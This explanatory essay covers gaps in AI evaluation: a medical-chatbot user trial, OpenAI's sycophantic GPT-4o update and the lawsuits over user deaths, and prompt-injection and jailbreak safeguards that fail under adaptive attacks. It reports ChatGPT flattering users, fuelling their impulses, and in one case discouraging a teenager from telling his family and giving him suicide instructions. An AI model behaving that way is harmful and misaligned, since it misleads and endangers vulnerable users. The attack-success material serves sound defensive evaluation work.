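The trial compares people alone, AI alone, and people with AI, which is the minimum that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends. That paper is about harmful uses of AI, but its measures also apply here. One divides the score of people with AI by the score of people alone or of AI alone, whichever is higher. For the level of care, this gives at most 44.2 ÷ 56.3, or 0.79. Because the result is below 1, people with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone.

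### Where the conversations broke down

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Much of the trouble arose because people told the models too little. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

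In another scenario the patient had bleeding around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only one participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a well-known warning sign, and a doctor would have asked about it.

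Participants also failed to use good suggestions. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, but only about a third of participants' final answers included one. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

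The models also made mistakes. One gave a user in Britain part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, recommended calling the Australian emergency line. Such mistakes did not seem to put participants off the technology. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. A developer who judged the product by customer satisfaction would have thought it was doing well.

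### Why exam questions and simulated patients did not predict this

To check whether a benchmark could have predicted this problem, the researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions. The models usually got more than 60% right, roughly the pass mark for humans, but their scores had almost no relation to how well participants did with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

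This makes sense because the writer of an exam question has already decided which symptoms matter and described them clearly, which is the part that participants found hard. Doctors normally do this part by taking the patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis from the referral letter and history alone in 66 of 80 new patients.

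Many evaluators now have a second language model play the patient, which is cheaper than using human participants. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, telling it that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday language. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. This was well below the 94.9% that the models scored alone, so the simulation reproduced some of the loss, but it was still far above the human result. Scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were also no more likely to be hard for people. The simulated patients' results varied little between attempts. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they either chose the right level of care in all ten attempts or got it wrong in all ten.

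Real participants varied much more than simulated patients. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be due to stress, and so got narrow answers. One deliberately held back symptoms to check the chatbot's diagnosis against them later. An evaluator could instruct a simulated patient to do these things, but would first have to know that people do them.

The trial's participants weren't ill and were paid £2.25 to take part, so it is hard to know how large the gap would be among real patients. Someone whose own stomach hurts doesn't need to look up where the pain is, and may be more careful about the answer or too frightened to think clearly.

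An ordinary usability test, in which people who resemble the future users try to do a realistic task, would have revealed the problem. The trial doesn't show whether the companies behind the three models had run such tests. None of the three was a specifically medical product, so a tester could have tried many likely uses without reaching this one, but by 2024 the public's interest in asking chatbots about symptoms was well known.

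### Nurses in Thailand and radiologists reading scans

Google found similar problems with a system that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. In earlier tests it had been about as accurate as specialists. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system rejected photographs that weren't clear enough, which were about a fifth of the 1,838 it received in the first six months. Many clinics had no properly darkened room to take the pictures in. After a rejection, nurses had to try again or refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections made the queues longer. Google did do the human factors work of observing the clinics, but only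 after it had established the model's accuracy.

Experts can also trust a machine too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. Radiologists can also trust AI too little. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment with chest X-rays in which radiologists did no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI alone. An evaluator can't just subtract a few points from the model's score to account for the human, because people may follow bad advice or ignore good advice.

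### What medicine already asks for

Medicine has established ways of checking for these problems. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2022, covers early trials in which clinicians use an AI system on real patients. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers should describe the users and their training, the human factors methods they applied, how usable the system was, and how often and why users disagreed with it. A reporting guideline can't force anyone to test usability, but researchers who know they will have to report on it have a reason to test it.

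In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells makers of medical devices to identify the tasks in which a user's mistake could cause serious harm, and then to watch representative users carry out those tasks in realistic conditions. It suggests testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses or patients at home. For a medical chatbot, the critical tasks would surely include telling it when a headache began. Fifteen people might well have been enough to reveal that users leave out information, since about half of the first messages in Bean and colleagues' sample were incomplete.

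The guidance applies to medical devices, and a general-purpose chatbot that people ask about headaches usually doesn't count as one. Singh also called for more regulatory oversight of clinical software after the first Epic study. The existing methods don't cover all the products that need them, and an evaluator with a machine learning background may never have come across these methods.

### Whether newer models and interfaces close the gap

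Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024, and today's models are much stronger. The team expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but doubted whether users would get better results. Some later studies suggest that better design can narrow the gap between how models perform in tests and how they perform with users.

The largest study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, had 13,917 Fitbit users describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before listing possible diagnoses, and were on average about 28% more accurate. Accuracy was similar whether the chatbot used standard questions from medical training or came up with its own. In a sample of 517 cases, the chatbot's list was more likely to contain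 the right diagnosis than lists by doctors who had read the same conversation.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can compensate for patients not knowing what to mention. It doesn't show whether patients then act on what they learn, because Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chatbot's diagnoses, not what users believed or decided afterwards. They could check accuracy only for the people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, about 9% of them.

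People with some medical training seem to get more out of the same technology. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. For one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. The students with a model presumably knew what to tell it and could recognise a good answer. However, Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model helped qualified doctors only marginally.

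Purpose-built medical tools may do better than general chatbots. Cotte and colleagues studied both what patients intended to do and the care they received (summarised by Xi, 2026, in *2 Minute Medicine*). They found that patients were less uncertain after using an AI symptom checker and used health services more appropriately.

Google has also tried a chatbot on 98 patients at a clinic in Boston, up to five days before their appointments. Its suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six (Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026)). The study had no comparison group, and a chatbot with a doctor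 watching is a different system from the one that people use alone at home.

Other research has gone back to testing the model alone, which is also harder than it looks. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. It recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies, according to the abstract in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it also recommended too much urgency in 65% of non-urgent cases.

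*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) then showed how much such numbers depend on the test. The 52% came from only four of the 60 cases, each tested in 16 variations. The chatbot also had to answer with a single letter and was not allowed to ask questions. In an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote, three models chose the right letter at most 24% of the time, but always recommended emergency care when they could answer in their own words.

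When Fraile Navarro and colleagues put the four original emergencies to six other models, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers under the original rules and in 50% when they answered freely. This suggests that the original test wasn't simply unfair to the chatbot. Many of the free answers told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign was present. The safety of that advice depends on whether the patient checks for the sign and judges it correctly, which a test without patients can't measure.

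None of these studies repeats Bean and colleagues' comparison using a current model and untrained users. There is also little evidence of what people do after talking to a chatbot. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a September 2026 review, found that research on whether people follow a chatbot's advice relied largely on what they said they would do. The gap between how chatbots do in tests and how they do with users has probably narrowed for those that ask good questions, but it is hard to tell whether it has for the general-purpose chatbots that most people use.

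Evaluators still rely on simulated patients. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (October 2026) tested whether nine models give in to a patient's mistaken ideas about their illness, and *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (November 2026) assessed a tool that decides how urgently people need emergency care. Both used a language model as the patient. Simulated patients cost little, can't be harmed and behave the same way with every model tested. But real patients behave differently from one another, and Bean and colleagues had already found that simulated patients were a poor guide to which scenarios people would get wrong.

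## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that flattered its users

Participants in the medical chatbot trial talked to a model about one or two invented illnesses, whereas many people talk to ChatGPT about their own lives every day for months. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version praised and agreed with users so much that the company withdrew it within days.

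AI researchers call this behavior sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The update also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two explanations, the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

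### How OpenAI tested the update

Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful, which they tried on some of ChatGPT's users. In this kind of trial, called an A/B test, some people get the new version and the rest keep the old one. The version that OpenAI released had gone through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of tasks in maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
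| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users liked it and were more likely to come back daily |
| Expert testing, or "vibe check" | How the model feels to talk to | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

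None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI was still working on its own test. OpenAI released the update because its scores were good, despite the unease of a few testers.

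The accounts differ on how specific that unease was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the testers had identified the problem before launch.

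The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The previous version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding.

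An A/B test is poor at catching this sort of drift because it compares each new version only with the current one. If every update is slightly more flattering than the last, each comparison can look acceptable while the chatbot gets steadily worse. Running the same sycophancy test on every version would show the trend.

### How approval ratings reward flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people may press it when a reply is correct or merely pleasant.

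OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show how that could happen. A user asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 9 out of 10 on the main signal and 6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. If user ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are:

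honest reply = 9(1 − *w*) + 6*w* = 9 − 3*w*

flattering reply = 7(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 7 + 2*w*

| Weight of user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 35% | 7.95 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 8.0 |

The flattering reply beats the honest one once the weight passes 40%. If the weight starts at 20% and engineers make two changes that each add 15 percentage points, either change alone raises it to only 35%, but both together raise it to 50% and put the flattering reply ahead. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment was that its changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data had each looked beneficial, but may have made the model more flattering in combination. System safety engineers look for this pattern, as in the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs and software each worked as specified. OpenAI tested the combined model, but not for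 flattery.

The A/B test had the same weakness as the training. A model that has learned to win thumbs-ups will do well in a trial that counts them. Flattery could therefore get past both of OpenAI's checks on quality, even though they looked separate.

### What a human factors specialist would have asked

A human factors specialist would have started by asking who uses ChatGPT, for how long and in what state of mind. OpenAI admitted that the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. Some users were talking to it for many hours a day. A person who is lonely, manic or suicidal may like an agreeable reply as much as anyone else but be much more likely to come to harm by acting on it.

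The specialist would also have asked what happens over weeks, including whether people still see their friends, sleep normally and check what the chatbot tells them. OpenAI did record whether people in its trial came back each day, and counted it as good news if they did. But people can return to a chatbot because it is useful or because they have become dependent on it, and evaluators have to talk to some of the users to tell the difference.

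In 2020, OpenAI staff looked into Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends, and found users who seemed to depend on them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the underlying model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

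In autumn 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers also worked with specialists in human-computer interaction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to find out whether a more humanlike voice affected people's emotional well-being. They analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more.

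OpenAI had already run a study of the kind a human factors specialist would want, but by its own account it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its pre-release tests. The record shows that the company skipped this step, though some people there clearly knew why it mattered.

### What tests of single replies miss

A woman might tell a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, and the chatbot might reply that her feelings make sense and offer to talk whenever she likes. An evaluator would probably pass that reply. But if she gets a similar reply every night for two months and stops calling her sister, the harm comes from the replies together, and grading them one at a time will not reveal it.

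Safeguards can also fail in a long conversation even if they rarely fail in a short one. If each reply has a chance *p* of being unsafe, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply among *n* is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model fails in 0.1% of its replies, a test of single replies will find almost nothing wrong, but the chance of at least one failure over 200 replies is 18%. If the failure rate rises to 1% after the first 100 replies, that chance is 67%. The test would measure 0.1% in both cases because it covers only the start of a conversation.

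These figures are invented, but the rise is real. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

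Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but had not been looking for such crises.

When OpenAI did look, it estimated that large numbers of people showed signs of trouble in a given week. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates. It also reports how psychiatrists and psychologists compared GPT-4o with an updated version of GPT-5, the model that replaced it as the default, on difficult conversations. The third column below assumes 800 million weekly users, the figure in the Times investigation.

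| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% (677 reviewed) |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% (630 reviewed) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% (507 reviewed) |

These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many would have been ill or suicidal anyway. They are also uncertain, because these signs are rare and a detector will raise many false alarms, as with sepsis. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable.

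OpenAI's automated tests showed a larger improvement. On difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A different model would tend to do better on such cases even if it were no better overall. OpenAI also wrote the definition of good behavior, trained the model to follow it and scored the result.

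An outside comparison gives some support for the improvement. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, which rates technology for children, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

### The lawsuits over users' deaths

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot suggested a crisis hotline several times, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him instructions. He died two weeks before the April 25 update, so all his conversations were with earlier versions, which OpenAI did not withdraw.

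His parents sued in August 2025. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI (*California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, National Law Review, 2026). The group had grown to 33 by December (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, Focal News, 2026). *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) gives a higher total, but 30 of those suits concern a school shooting.

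Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026, citing sycophancy as evidence that the company was manipulating users and building dependency, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). California's attorney general sued the company in November over what he calls deceptive safety claims, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

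The rulings reported so far are procedural. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. In the California cases, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The company has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but the claim that this caused any particular death remains an allegation.

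### Testing long conversations and vulnerable users

OpenAI now tests every new model for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. It also built long test conversations from the real situations most likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. The MIT team tested GPT-5 in simulated conversations about mental health crises. The model had improved significantly but still responded poorly to people who said they felt addicted to chatbots.

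Testers have paid less attention to users' ages. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, tested three versions of Llama Guard, a filter for unsafe messages, on 130 prompts about schoolwork. The filters caught only 48% to 51% of the 65 unsafe prompts, but 37 of those were about cheating, which the filters may never have been trained to treat as dangerous. A language model wrote the prompts from reports of 13 real incidents, and each prompt was a single message. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the filters would protect a lonely 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot every night.

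Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that evaluators test AI against an imagined typical adult. They propose measuring how long people take to end a session, how often they return, and how much time they spend with AI compared with other people. They worry most about people over 65, who may find it harder to judge what a chatbot is and may have fewer friends to ask, but who still make large financial and medical decisions. Williams and Scurrell found no tests designed for users whose judgement is declining. Nobody has yet tried their scheme, and they offer no evidence that it would catch more problems than existing tests.

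### The warning that OpenAI overrode

OpenAI's testers said that something was wrong with the update, but the company launched it anyway. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to give the results of the automated tests and the A/B test more weight than the testers' warnings. If he is right, the testers lacked authority, and the added knowledge of a human factors specialist would not have helped.

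This seems mostly right, because OpenAI knew about sycophancy, had written a rule against it and was already building a test for it. But training in system safety or human factors might have made the warning harder to dismiss. The testers were experienced model designers who judged how the chatbot felt to talk to. A specialist could have written 50 conversations in which a user proposes something reckless, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, and counted how often the old and new versions encouraged it. Managers could still have overruled that evidence, but they find a count harder to overrule than a tester's impression.

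After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches of models that behaved badly, even when A/B tests looked good. GPT-5, released that August, flattered people less, and some users complained that it was cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that listed goals including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

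## Safeguards tested only against attackers who do not adapt

Some users try to make AI models misbehave, and developers build safeguards to stop them, such as filters that block dangerous messages and training that teaches a model to refuse. An attacker can study a safeguard and look for a way round it, so evaluators can't test safeguards the way they test a model's skill at maths.

In a static test, evaluators run a fixed list of attacks, often ones that worked on older systems. In an adaptive test, the attackers know how the safeguard works and keep revising their attempts. Researchers have repeatedly announced safeguards that looked strong until someone ran a good adaptive test.

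### Why a high average can mislead

Suppose a bank puts a filter in front of its chatbot to block messages containing phrases common in past attacks. In a test, the filter blocks 990 of 1,000 attacks collected from the internet. A security specialist then reads how the filter works and writes 20 new attacks without those phrases, and all 20 get through.

Both results are correct. Attackers succeed 1% of the time if they pick at random from the old list, and 100% of the time if they have read how the filter works. But a real attacker has no reason to pick at random and needs only one attack that works.

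Running more random tests doesn't solve this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion tries. Ordinary users would hardly ever meet such a fault, but an attacker who finds it may be able to use it repeatedly.

Since the nineteenth century, security specialists have assumed that attackers will find out how a defence works, so they would not rely on the bank keeping its filter's workings secret. A good lock stays shut even if the thief has taken an identical one apart, because only the key is secret.

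### The retests of 2018 and 2020

AI researchers learned much of this from image classifiers. An attacker can change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier mislabels it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner retested nine defences against such changes, all from papers that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. They broke six completely and one partly, under the same conditions in which the inventors had claimed the defences were secure.

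All seven defences interfered with the usual way of searching for harmful changes to a picture. The harmful changes still existed, and a better search found them. For four of the seven, the share of pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly under attack was:

| Defence | Inventors' test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding the pixels and training on attacks | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the picture first | Over 60% | 0% |
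| PixelDefend, which tries to clean the picture | 46% | 9% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the picture | 33% | 0% |

The inventors of the random resizing defence had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The two defences that survived were only 47% and 15% accurate under attack. Their inventors had tested them more rigorously, so they had made more modest claims.

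In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues, several of whom had written earlier retests, told researchers to start by writing down a threat model. Researchers should then assume that the attacker knows the defence and try as hard as they can to break it themselves. Carlini and colleagues called success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". They also included a long checklist of common mistakes, with a warning not to follow it mindlessly.

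By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose 13 of them and got past every one using only well-known tools (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). The developers had often reused an attack that broke someone else's defence without adapting it to their own. They knew they should test against adaptive attacks but were not very good at it. This is better evidence of missing skill than the earlier cases, because researchers publish how they tested and others can check it.

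### Twelve safeguards for language models

Attackers have two main ways to misuse a language model. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them instead of the user's.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 safeguards against adaptive attacks. Most of the safeguards' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. In the retest, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the safeguards. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate was 96%, compared with the 2% originally reported.

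Several of the safeguards are add-ons for AI agents. Nasr and colleagues tried these on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while hidden instructions try to divert it. These are their results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

| Safeguard | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
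| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard would have scored perfectly in a test that used only the fixed attack. PIGuard did hold up best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. The fixed attack also never worked on another model, GPT-5 Mini, even with no safeguard, while adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time. Someone who added a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini and ran only the fixed attack could have concluded that the filter worked perfectly.

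Nasr and colleagues assumed a strong attacker with plenty of computing power, and they warn against using their figures to rank the safeguards. They left out designs in which the agent settles on a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would have failed against those designs in most of the test scenarios. Such designs can handle fewer kinds of task, but their protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

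### What human red-teamers added

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search tried, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because it sets the combined results of many people against a single run of the search. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

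The contest also shows that a low average success rate does not mean a low worst-case risk. In one challenge protected by MELON, 0.4% of submissions succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance, someone who made 200 attempts would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Skilled attackers do better because they learn from their failures.

### Why the mistake came back

Nasr and colleagues think that researchers forgot the lessons of image classifiers when they moved on to language models, and that testing is now worse than it was a decade ago. Another explanation is that good automated attacks need little computing against image classifiers, but against language models they have been slow, expensive and often less effective than a clever person. Researchers also find it hard to attack their own safeguards wholeheartedly after months of work on them. Security training would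 help researchers remember the earlier lessons, and perhaps help them avoid going easy on their own work, but it wouldn't make the computing less expensive.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that developers of newer safeguards, which restrict what an agent can do, still report results mostly against fixed attacks, although some have attacked their own designs. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks automatically, and these succeeded at a meaningful rate against most safeguards that had stopped the fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against safeguards that fixed attacks rarely got past, but it ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable.

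A simpler safeguard, which checks a model's replies with ordinary program code, has done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups, in which the attacker tried to extract secrets from a model. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held ran this check on each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest to write when the developer knows exactly which words must not get out, and much harder to write for dangerous advice, which can take many forms.

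### Harms missing from the threat model

Even an adaptive attacker works from somebody's list of what counts as harm. If the list leaves out a language or a group of users, the attacker may never test that language or group. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls this the threat-model coverage gap.

Gaikwad draws a parallel with a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud by the security researcher Ross Anderson. Cryptographers had spent about two decades checking the mathematics behind such systems. The mathematics was sound, but almost all the fraud came from faulty software, careless installation and weak procedures. Anderson attributed the oversight to the evaluators' backgrounds, since people with mathematical training tend to look for mathematical attacks. Gaikwad thinks AI evaluators similarly write threat models that reflect their own countries and languages.

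To test this, he gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, harmful requests in six languages, taken from HarmBench, a standard English list. None of the 75 English replies he counted was unsafe. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, 35 of 375 replies (9.3%) were unsafe, with between five and eight in each language.

The sample is small, and the 375 results are not independent because they come from 75 requests, each translated five times. Software translated the requests and graded the replies, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba replies it marked as unsafe. The experiment also used English-speaking testers' existing list of harms. The experiment is fair evidence that a safeguard can fail in languages nobody tested, but it doesn't show Gaikwad's larger claim that the list lacks whole categories of harm.

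He also argues that automation can't close the gap, because searching a list more thoroughly won't reveal what is missing from it. Yet his own experiment was automated, and once somebody had thought of trying Swahili, it took about two hours on an ordinary computer. An evaluation team therefore needs people who would think of such an attack, but perhaps only a few.

If developers instead wait for problems to appear after release, they may never learn of some, such as a failure that harms people in rural Nigeria, because incident databases rely mainly on English-language news. Gaikwad accepts that fixing problems after release helps. In 2023, researchers jailbroke GPT-4 in 79% of attempts by using less common languages, far above his 9.3%, although the models and methods differ.

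An overall safety score also depends on which risk areas are tested. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) gave the models 25 prompts in each of ten areas. They averaged 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Leaving out that last area would have inflated every overall average, and an attacker would target it first. Contreras also writes that most AI development teams lack dedicated safety expertise, though his company sells a testing tool to such teams.

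The missing entry can even be the model under test, as it was when the security company Irregular ran hacking tests that were accidentally connected to the internet.

### When a static test is enough

Many real attackers don't adapt much. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers of machine learning systems use simple tactics in practice, and that threat models should account for the cost of an attack. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

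Google looked for prompt injections in an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Most were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions for AI systems to stay away. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but these were crude. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google searched for well-known phrases and left out most social media, so it would have missed many of the better attacks. The company expects more numerous and sophisticated attacks as AI agents make attacks cheaper to run.

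The bank's filter shows when the weakness of attackers matters. If a share *a* of attackers have read how it works and the rest use the old list, the overall success rate is:

(1 − *a*) × 1% + *a* × 100%

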